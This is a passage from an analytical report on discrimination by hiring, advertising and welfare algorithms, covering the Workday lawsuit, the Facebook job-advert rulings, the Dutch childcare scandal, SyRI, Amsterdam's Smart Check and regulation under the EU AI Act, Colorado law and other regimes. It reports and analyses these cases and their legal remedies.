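In the United States, applicants who sue over hiring software have to prove more of their case themselves, but they can use the courts to demand documents from the other side. The most important case is against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

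Workday replied that the employers had made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by carrying out part of their hiring. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The ruling meant that an applicant rejected by 100 companies could challenge their shared supplier without suing each company.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally approved a collective action against Workday for age discrimination. People over 40 have to join individually, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court refused another request to dismiss claims in June 2026. The case now includes disability claims and claims under California employment law. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply.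 Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd", since it would seem to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the classes could include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. It also argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each employer chose whether to switch them on. Workday says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include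 it, and would not give an opinion on causation.

According to Workday, applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from 112 employers that had used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison has limited value because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Finding out whether the features disadvantaged older people would require comparing the success rates of younger and older applicants at both groups of employers. The missing age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs than this comparison. Providers should also record which feature scored which application, since applicants have no way of knowing.

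The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. If the judge rejects the classes and breaks up the collective, each applicant would have to sue alone and may not be able to prove that the software was used on them.

### Two rulings on Facebook's job advertisements

People cannot complain about a job advertisement they never saw. The campaign group Global Witness therefore bought advertisements on Facebook for several kinds of job and asked the platform to show them to adults of either sex. In both the Netherlands and France, Facebook's software showed the advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women.

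In June 2023 Global Witness and women's rights organisations in the Netherlands and France complained to the national equality bodies. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated on grounds of sex. France's Defender of Rights found indirect discrimination in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would do about it. Meta disputed the French finding.

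When software targets job adverts by learning from what people click on, a woman who wants to be a mechanic is less likely to see a vacancy if other women have ignored similar ones. Her lack of response is then counted as further evidence that women are not interested. This weakens the best defence of the software, which is that it may only be reflecting people's interests. An advertiser could prevent the problem by paying for an equal number of views by each sex, but it would first have to know about it.

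Meta had already built a partial remedy in the United States. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements, it developed a system that compares the people who have seen an advertisement with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference between the two groups. Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements. This makes it hard to argue that a less discriminatory system was technically impossible in Europe.

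Neither European ruling is binding, so neither equality body could force Meta to change its software. The AI Act may eventually provide a stronger route, because it lists the targeting of job advertisements as a high-risk use and the AI Office supervises AI that is part of Facebook. But the high-risk rules begin only in December 2027, and Meta might claim the exemption for systems already on the market. Meta changes its software often, so whether it kept the exemption would depend on which design changes count as significant.

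### Getting the system changed

The complainants succeeded against Meta because organisations had the money and expertise to run a test that no individual would have thought of. Most authorities are not well placed to run such tests. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They also told the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, although staffing still depends on the EU budget.

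Even successful claims may not change the system. As Shavell's model predicts, an employer that expects few applicants to sue may find it cheaper to pay compensation than to replace the system.

Collective actions give companies a stronger financial reason to fix a system, because thousands of small claims can add up to more than the cost of a repair. Claimants can also share the cost of an expert to examine the pattern across all their claims. However, a court has to find that people who applied for different jobs have enough in common, which Workday disputes. In the EU, approved organisations can bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act, but the directive that allows these actions protects consumers and may not cover job applicants. A settlement can also pay the lawyers well and each applicant very little, so a judge should check whether it changes the software.

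A stronger remedy is to make a company delete its model. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years, and to delete the images and any models built from them. An order like this prevents a company from continuing to benefit from data it should not have used. But the commission has since given up disparate impact cases, so it is less likely to seek such an order over unequal results alone.

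Deleting a model is a poor remedy if the company can train a new one on the same biased records. For the housing office, correcting the records or removing one variable might do more good, and would let tenants keep a score that worked well for most of them. An order to change a model should therefore specify which disparity must fall, by how much and by when, and require someone independent to test the replacement on new cases. The AI Office could write these terms into a binding commitment and reopen the case if the company broke them.

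## What happened when welfare systems were examined

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved real versions of most of the housing office's problems. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits department of the Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" to choose which new or changed claims for childcare and housing benefit its staff should check by hand. The Ministerie van Financiën (finance ministry) explained how the model worked in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Every month the model gave each claim a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

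One indicator recorded whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. The department included it because a criminal group had recently used Bulgarian nationals to defraud the benefits system, and because staff believed that claimants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. A second nationality did not raise a Dutch citizen's score.

The childcare model learned from claims that staff had already checked, including those the model itself had selected. As its training data came to include more correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, the nationality indicator lost its predictive value. The department dropped the indicator for that reason in October 2018, when nobody had yet ruled that it was discriminatory.

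In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority's *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* concluded that using nationality in the tax administration's childcare benefit model was unnecessary, because a less intrusive method was available. It also found the use discriminatory, because the difference in treatment was out of proportion to its purpose. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for that. The authority later fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros, according to Nextens.

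Some disparities would have remained without the nationality indicator. The 1,000 childcare claims with the highest scores over-represented people without Dutch nationality, as well as single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes below 20,000 euros. The ministry said this was partly because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

### What the algorithm did and what the law did

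A high score led to a check, and the staff who carried it out did not know the score or the reason for the selection. They asked parents for documents. The department wrongly reduced the benefit if parents did not send the documents or if it failed to record them properly. New claimants sometimes waited months for their first payment.

The worst harm came from the rules on repayment. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" approach. A parent who received 12,000 euros for a year of childcare but could not prove she had paid 500 euros of her own contribution could have to repay the whole 12,000. If officials decided she had acted with malice or gross negligence, she could not pay in instalments. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that some parents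 lost their jobs, marriages, health and homes, and that 10,000 or more were labelled as fraudsters. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives a later estimate of nearly 35,000, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

The model did not select all of these parents. A separate team looked for organised fraud, often by investigating a childcare agency and everyone who used it. The inquiry found that officials pursued whole groups this way even though they knew that some of the parents were law-abiding. The tax authority told the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that the team did not use the model to choose its cases, though the team sometimes looked up the scores of people already under suspicion. In two cases the team requested data on every claimant of a particular nationality, and the Autoriteit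 Persoonsgegevens found its use of nationality discriminatory as well.

Even a perfectly fair model would have selected some parents for checks under a law that could ruin them over a small mistake. Under a milder law, a biased model would still have caused unlawful discrimination and late payments, but few debts of this size. The department had intended the model to prevent large repayments by catching errors early, but the Ministerie van Financiën admitted that the checks often caused them because the law was so harsh. An audit of the model alone would therefore have missed the main danger, while an impact assessment that traced what happened to parents from selection to repayment could have found it.

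### Why the existing controls failed

In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. After hearing the department's explanation, he said the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Over the following years the department evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield, but it did not properly examine whom the model was selecting until late 2019. Officials at the social affairs ministry had also warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents.

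The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017. When it asked questions, the tax authority replied that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch claimants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits department corrected this reply almost two years later, in April 2019. The data protection authority had strong powers, but at first it relied on what the tax authority told it.

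The department eventually wrote a data protection impact assessment for the model. Its managers adopted the assessment in March 2021, sixteen months after staff had stopped using the model.

Going to court did little to help parents, because until October 2019 the administrative courts upheld the strict approach, which the 2020 inquiry considered harsher than the law required. The inquiry concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and that for years "parents never had a chance". It did not examine the risk profiles that used nationality, because they were outside its remit.

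A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that the state had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that agencies had disregarded legal safeguards for data. It also blamed the practice of justifying anti-fraud work by the money it would recover, which gave agencies a reason to look for fraud where there was none. The inquiry warned that the causes were still present and recommended a larger budget for the data protection authority.

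The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each victim at least 30,000 euros, but it is still trying to put things right. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling claims for further compensation completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675 to make everyone entitled an offer by the end of 2027. Accepting parents who were not victims has contributed to the delays. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), seven people involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. A Hague court has now held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to *Een uitspraak van de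 Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

### The SyRI judgment

Another Dutch system was struck down five months before the data protection authority reported on the childcare model. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records from municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax authority and other bodies to find people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. It awarded points for each risk indicator. Analysts at the social affairs inspectorate then reviewed the cases above a threshold, partly to remove false positives, before the government issued a "risk report" on anyone. The government did not notify people about these reports, although they could ask about them.

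A group of human rights lawyers, privacy organisations and others sued the state in 2018, and a trade union later joined them. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), found that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects the right to respect for private life.

The court accepted much of the state's case. It agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify linking files, and did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked. But the law revealed neither the risk indicators nor how the model worked. The state said that its inspectors had validated the model, but the judges could not check this. Almost any kind of personal data could go into the system, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. People who were the subject of a risk report could hardly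 contest it, and everyone else had no way to tell whether the state had used their data properly.

The claimants also argued that SyRI was discriminatory. The state confirmed that it had used the system only in "problem districts", where closer scrutiny would tend to find more irregularities and confirm the area's reputation. The court held that using SyRI only in these districts was not necessarily unlawful. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, but it saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on poverty or an immigrant background, and it could not assess whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

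This makes the case a useful model for people who cannot inspect a system. They would struggle to prove a disparity, but they can show that the state has given nobody the means to check for one. But the residents of those districts still do not know whether the system treated them unfairly, and a government could respond by publishing its indicators and continuing the same selection.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

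Amsterdam wanted to avoid these mistakes when, in 2019, it began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to predict which welfare applications needed further investigation. Caseworkers were deciding which applications to investigate, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

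The model used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model that people can read. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment and an IAMA, the Dutch human rights assessment. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff also had training and instructions meant to stop them from trusting the model too much.

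The city consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council called for the project to stop. It argued that processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later examined the system. The city gave them its code, documents and several versions of the model. Because privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required trust. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier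 results, though Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to receive a wrongful flag as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Lighthouse also published these results for the original model:

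| Measure | Without Dutch nationality | With Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% worse off. But someone whose application was in order would care more about the third measure, by which people without Dutch nationality were 70% worse off. By the fourth, Dutch applicants were worse off. The measures conflict because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of the applications from people without Dutch nationality deserved investigation, against 47% of the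 others.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. The gap by nationality almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap widened in the share of flags that were wrong, and the disadvantage for full-time parents grew. The city told the journalists that it had not checked for bias against people with children.

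### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and a different bias appeared. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The journalists also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation.

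Lighthouse Reports blames part of the poor performance on a threshold that was too low. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias had reversed.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It says the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers assessed the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says they did, but Lighthouse says the model had fully replaced them, which would mean there was no direct comparison between the two.

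The finding about bias is easier to reconcile, because 1,600 applications are not many. Suppose, for illustration, that half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, about 22%, roughly 15% of the time. A pilot of this size could easily give the city reason to worry about bias without establishing whether the model was biased.

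Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team wanted another 12 months of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city's register entry for the pilot, last changed in September 2025, still lists fairer treatment and better accuracy than staff among the pilot's advantages.

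Supporters of careful testing can fairly call this a success, since the city stopped before it had scored many people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the system should never have reached a pilot. He argued that balancing the results by nationality could disadvantage women with a migration background, and that smaller groups would always remain untested. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people entitled to benefits who have not applied. That algorithm could also be biased, but its mistakes would be much less harmful than wrongful investigations.

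### Rotterdam and France

Rotterdam's welfare algorithm received much less testing. It ranked people already on benefits by their risk of fraud, using information that included their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Fluency is an obvious proxy for ethnic origin, and a remark about clothing depends on the caseworker who wrote it. Lighthouse's 2023 investigation found that the system was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It has since suspended the system.

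The French family benefits agency, CNAF, likewise confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have gone to court, claiming that the algorithm discriminates against disabled people and people with low incomes. Without an audit, CNAF had no test results of its own with which to answer this claim, though the lack of an audit does not prove the claim true.

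### Who found the problem, and how late

| System | What exposed the problem | Exposure by then |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits | A tip to the data protection authority, then its investigation | More than five years of scoring by nationality |
| SyRI | A lawsuit by outside organisations | Six years under the contested law |
| Smart Check | The city's own tests before use and during the pilot | A few months, nearly 1,600 applications |
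| Rotterdam | Journalists' tests | The city had already ranked recipients |
| France | Journalists' questions and a lawsuit | The agency was already scoring claimants |

Only Amsterdam found the problem itself, by measuring outcomes for each group. Its impact assessments had not predicted that the bias would reverse, the explainable model did not prevent the reversal, and the corrected model had looked fair in tests before use. The Participation Council had objected about a year before the pilot began, after the project team presented a bias analysis to it. The council correctly identified discrimination as a risk and questioned whether the benefits justified that risk.

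None of these cases shows that human selection is fairer. In the childcare scandal, human investigators also singled out nationalities. Amsterdam is the only one of the five cases for which the sources compare the model with the caseworkers it was meant to improve on. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In the first test, the model was worse for vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. After the correction it looked substantially fairer, but in the pilot it too was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

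Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that stopping it was also a decision to go back to a biased process. That is a good reason to test caseworkers as thoroughly as algorithms, though it doesn't justify using an algorithm that has failed its own test. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 the city had postponed the report several times.

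## How governments have combined, delayed and withdrawn these checks

Amsterdam's measurements of how Smart Check treated different groups were largely voluntary. Several governments have passed or proposed laws that would require other organisations to do similar checks, but few of the strictest requirements apply yet. The EU has postponed its main requirements, and Colorado repealed its own before they took effect.

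| Regime and status | Who must comply | Check before use, and who does it | What people are told | After deployment | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules: delayed to December 2027 (listed uses) and August 2028 (products) | Providers and deployers | Most providers of listed systems assess their own; some deployers assess effects on rights | Entry in an EU database; notice to people affected | Monitoring, logs, incident reports | National authorities; AI Office for some systems |
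| Colorado's 2024 act: repealed in May 2026 | Developers and deployers | Deployer's own impact assessment | Public statement; notice to people affected | Risk management; reports of discrimination | Attorney general |
| Colorado's 2026 act: applies from January 2027 | Developers and deployers | None | Notice beforehand; description of an unfavourable decision | Correction of data, human review, records | Attorney general |
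| California's privacy rules: in force since January 2026, with duties on automated decisions from January 2027 | Larger businesses, not public bodies | Business's own risk assessment | Notice beforehand; explanation on request | Opt-out or appeal; periodic reassessment | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: in force since January 2026 | Companies that develop AI or offer products using it | Company's own review; rights assessment encouraged | Notice to users | Risk management, human oversight, records | Science ministry |
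| Brazil's bill 2338/2023: approved by the Senate in December 2024 | Developers and deployers | Own impact assessment for high-risk systems | Conclusions of the assessment | Updates, incident reports | Data protection authority and sector regulators |
| Framework Convention on AI: open for signature since September 2024, not in force at the end of 2025 | States that ratify it | Risk and impact assessment; each state decides who does it | Largely left to each state | Monitoring and repeated assessment | National oversight bodies; states report to each other |
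| New York City's hiring law: in force since July 2023 | Employers | Independent auditor | Summary of the audit | New audit every year | City department |
| Canada's assessment: in force | Federal departments | Department's own questionnaire, with peer review from level II | Completed assessment | Monitoring of results | Treasury Board |

Only New York City's law requires an outside auditor to check every covered system, and employers can often decide that the law does not cover theirs. Elsewhere, the organisation that wants to sell or use a system usually does most of the checking itself.

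### How the EU decides which systems are high-risk

A safety component of a regulated product, such as AI software that guides a surgical robot, is high-risk under the AI Act if product law requires an outside assessment of the product. An AI system can also be high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan.

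Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only certain kinds of minor work. These include narrow procedural tasks, such as putting CVs into a standard format, and improving work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's report. The exemption also covers preparatory tasks and tools that spot unusual patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.

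The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. The housing office therefore could not avoid the rules by calling its fraud score preparatory. The Act lists systems that public bodies use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The office might still argue that its use isn't on the list because choosing files to investigate does none of these things. That would be hard to maintain under its original plan, in which selecting a file stopped the payments.

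The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, show this documentation to the authorities on request, and register the system in the EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International and other groups, points out that without registration, authorities might not have known which providers had exempted themselves.

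The EU kept the registration but shortened the public entry. Providers no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or summarise why they consider it exempt, though they must still name the legal condition they rely on. The European Parliament and Council call the shorter entry more proportionate because exempt systems pose no significant risk. That is true only if the provider classified its system correctly, which outsiders will now find harder to check.

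### How providers check their own systems

A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling high-risk hiring software. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For most listed uses, the provider does this alone. It reviews its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the software as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system. It must repeat the assessment if it later modifies the system substantially.

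Of the listed uses, the Act may require an outside assessor only for biometric systems. A CE mark on hiring software will mean that the provider has declared its own product compliant.

Technical standards are supposed to make these declarations more reliable. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The first standard covers quality management, so it can help a company organise its testing but not decide how large a gap between men's and women's selection rates is acceptable.

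Supporters of self-assessment can fairly argue that compulsory outside approval would have caused an even longer delay, since member states have been slow to set up the outside assessment the Act already requires. But FRA's interviews suggest that many providers do not know how to assess risks to rights, so a provider can sign its declaration in good faith without ever having considered the right to social security. National authorities could compensate by inspecting a sample of declarations soon after the rules start to apply, beginning with systems that affect people's income or housing.

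### The 2026 postponement

The duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules mainly because delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had originally wanted the rules for listed uses to start six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, and no later than December 2027.

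Industry groups disagreed about whether to link the start dates to the standards, according to a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the link. Telecoms companies asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates, which the Parliament and Council chose. Companies now know when the duties begin, but if the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, there will be pressure for another delay.

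EDRi and its partners opposed any postponement. They argued that the EU should have dealt with the problem through guidance and better-funded authorities, and that people will now be exposed to harmful systems for longer without the Act's protection. They also objected that the Commission had relied heavily on discussions with industry without producing a robust impact assessment. The Commission defended the changes as "technical in nature", which is hard to accept because they postpone most of the Act's protections against discrimination.

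Missing standards are a good reason to delay duties that depend on them, such as the provider's conformity assessment, but a weaker reason to delay the fundamental rights impact assessment. For that assessment, the housing office needs to know how its tenants live and what happens when their payments stop, which no technical standard will cover. The regulation also postponed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, although a deployer could meet it with a short letter.

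The exemption for systems already on the market may matter more than the delay. It lasts until a system's design changes significantly, and it covers every unit of the same type and model because only the date of the first sale counts. A provider that sells its hiring software to one employer in November 2027 can sell the same version to 500 more in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

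EDRi warns that this encourages providers to get systems onto the market before the deadline. The exemption could also discourage repairs, because a provider that redesigned its software to remove the career-break deduction might make a significant change and so take on all the duties it had avoided. Systems for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030, so the housing office's tenants would eventually be better protected than applicants to a private employer. Equality and data protection law apply to all of these systems, even while they are exempt.

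The regulation also takes AI in machinery out of the Act's general regime. The Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028. EDRi objects that machinery law covers product safety, while a system that sets the pace of work in a factory can also monitor workers or discriminate against them. The new rules must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which partly addresses EDRi's objection. But they will take the form of health and safety requirements, and it is unclear how much protection against discrimination these can include.

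Medium-sized companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover below 150 million euros can now also use the simplified documentation previously reserved for smaller firms. This saves them work, but a company of 700 people can sell a fraud-scoring system to every benefits office in a country.

### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite expressing "reservations".

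The main duties were due to begin in February 2026. In 2025 Polis called a special session, partly to reconsider the law, but legislators failed to agree on substantial changes and postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge the law on free speech and equal protection grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

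EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the state removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. From January 2027, a deployer must instead tell people that it uses automated technology in a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The person can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, ask for a review by a trained employee who can change the result.

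These rights would do little for a woman whom hiring software had marked down for a career break. The notice might lead her to ask why she was rejected, but she would have no inaccurate data to correct. The reviewer might invite her to an interview. But nobody would have to compare the selection rates of women and men, so the software could keep marking down other applicants with career breaks who did not ask for a review.

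Industry critics had complained that the 2024 law was too broad, too uncertain and potentially too expensive for companies adopting AI. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, also sponsored the replacement. He called the first law "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Polis had already supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state regulation of AI. He signed the new law on the same day as a bill on reviewing state rules. Discussing the rules bill, he said he wanted the least regulation that would achieve the best outcome.

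EPIC, a privacy group, says the change removes important safety and testing requirements and that many likely users of automated decisions are exempt. The law firm Goodwin takes a more favourable view. Its *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law removes earlier exemptions for banks and narrows those for healthcare organisations. The law also covers any technology that is more than a trivial factor in a decision, which Goodwin considers a lower threshold than before. Byte Back reads the same wording as narrower, because the output must actually affect the outcome. Under either reading, the supermarket chain that avoided New York's law by giving its software's score a weight of 33% would probably have to comply in Colorado.

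### Whether liability can replace the missing tests

Goodwin argues that companies may keep testing their systems because of how the new law handles liability. Individuals cannot sue under the law, and the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before seeking penalties. But people can still bring claims under existing discrimination law. The new law divides responsibility for those claims between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can pass its share to the other by contract. A developer that could once have left the risk with its customers therefore has a reason to check whether its software discriminates.

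This is plausible for a large developer with many customers, but there are reasons to expect companies to test less than under the old law. The 2024 act gave companies a defence if they found and corrected a violation through their own testing and also followed a recognised risk framework. The new law has no such defence, so a test that finds a disparity may become evidence for a claimant. The new notices make lawsuits more likely by revealing that a company used software, but they do not give applicants the group figures they would need to prove a disparity.

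The law also rules out joint liability. If a court values an applicant's loss at 50,000 dollars and finds the developer 60% responsible, she can collect 30,000 dollars from the developer and 20,000 from the employer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, she cannot recover its share from the employer. This is fair to the employer, but it leaves the applicant with the risk of a small developer's insolvency, one of Shavell's main reasons for preferring regulation.

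Colorado's privacy act may fill part of the gap. Goodwin points out that it may still require some deployers to carry out a risk assessment. Nobody can say whether the original duties would have worked better, because no company ever had to comply with them.

### An international treaty and three other approaches

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Article 16 requires states to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of the people whose rights are at stake, continue throughout a system's use and, where appropriate, include testing before its first use. States must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing and managing these risks.

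The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it had not taken effect by the end of 2025. Its duties apply to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, while each state chooses how to address risks from other companies. The EU intends to implement the convention mainly through the AI Act, so postponing the Act's high-risk rules also postpones much of what the convention would require in the EU.

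California's privacy rules still require a business to assess the risks to people's privacy before it uses automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending. From January 2027 it must also give people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out or appeal to a human. But these rules cover only technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer whose recruiters genuinely review every application would fall outside them, although Colorado's law would probably apply to the same process. Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing relevant when someone brings a discrimination claim. That gives employers a clearer reason to test than Colorado's new law does.

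South Korea relies more on encouragement. Companies must determine whether their AI is "high-impact", a category that includes hiring and loan decisions. If it is, they must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. They need only "endeavour" to assess its effects on fundamental rights, but public bodies are supposed to give preference to products assessed in this way, which could influence companies that sell to the government. The fines are unlikely to influence companies, since the maximum is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars) and the government said it would not impose any for at least the first year.

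The bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 is closer to the original European plan. It would require impact assessments with public conclusions for high-risk systems, and give people the right to receive an explanation, contest a decision and obtain human review. Fines could reach 50 million reais or 2% of turnover. After the Senate vote, the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies.

### What the checks cost

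Complaints about cost helped cause both the European delay and the Colorado repeal. The cost figures in the European debate are forecasts, however, because the duties had never applied.

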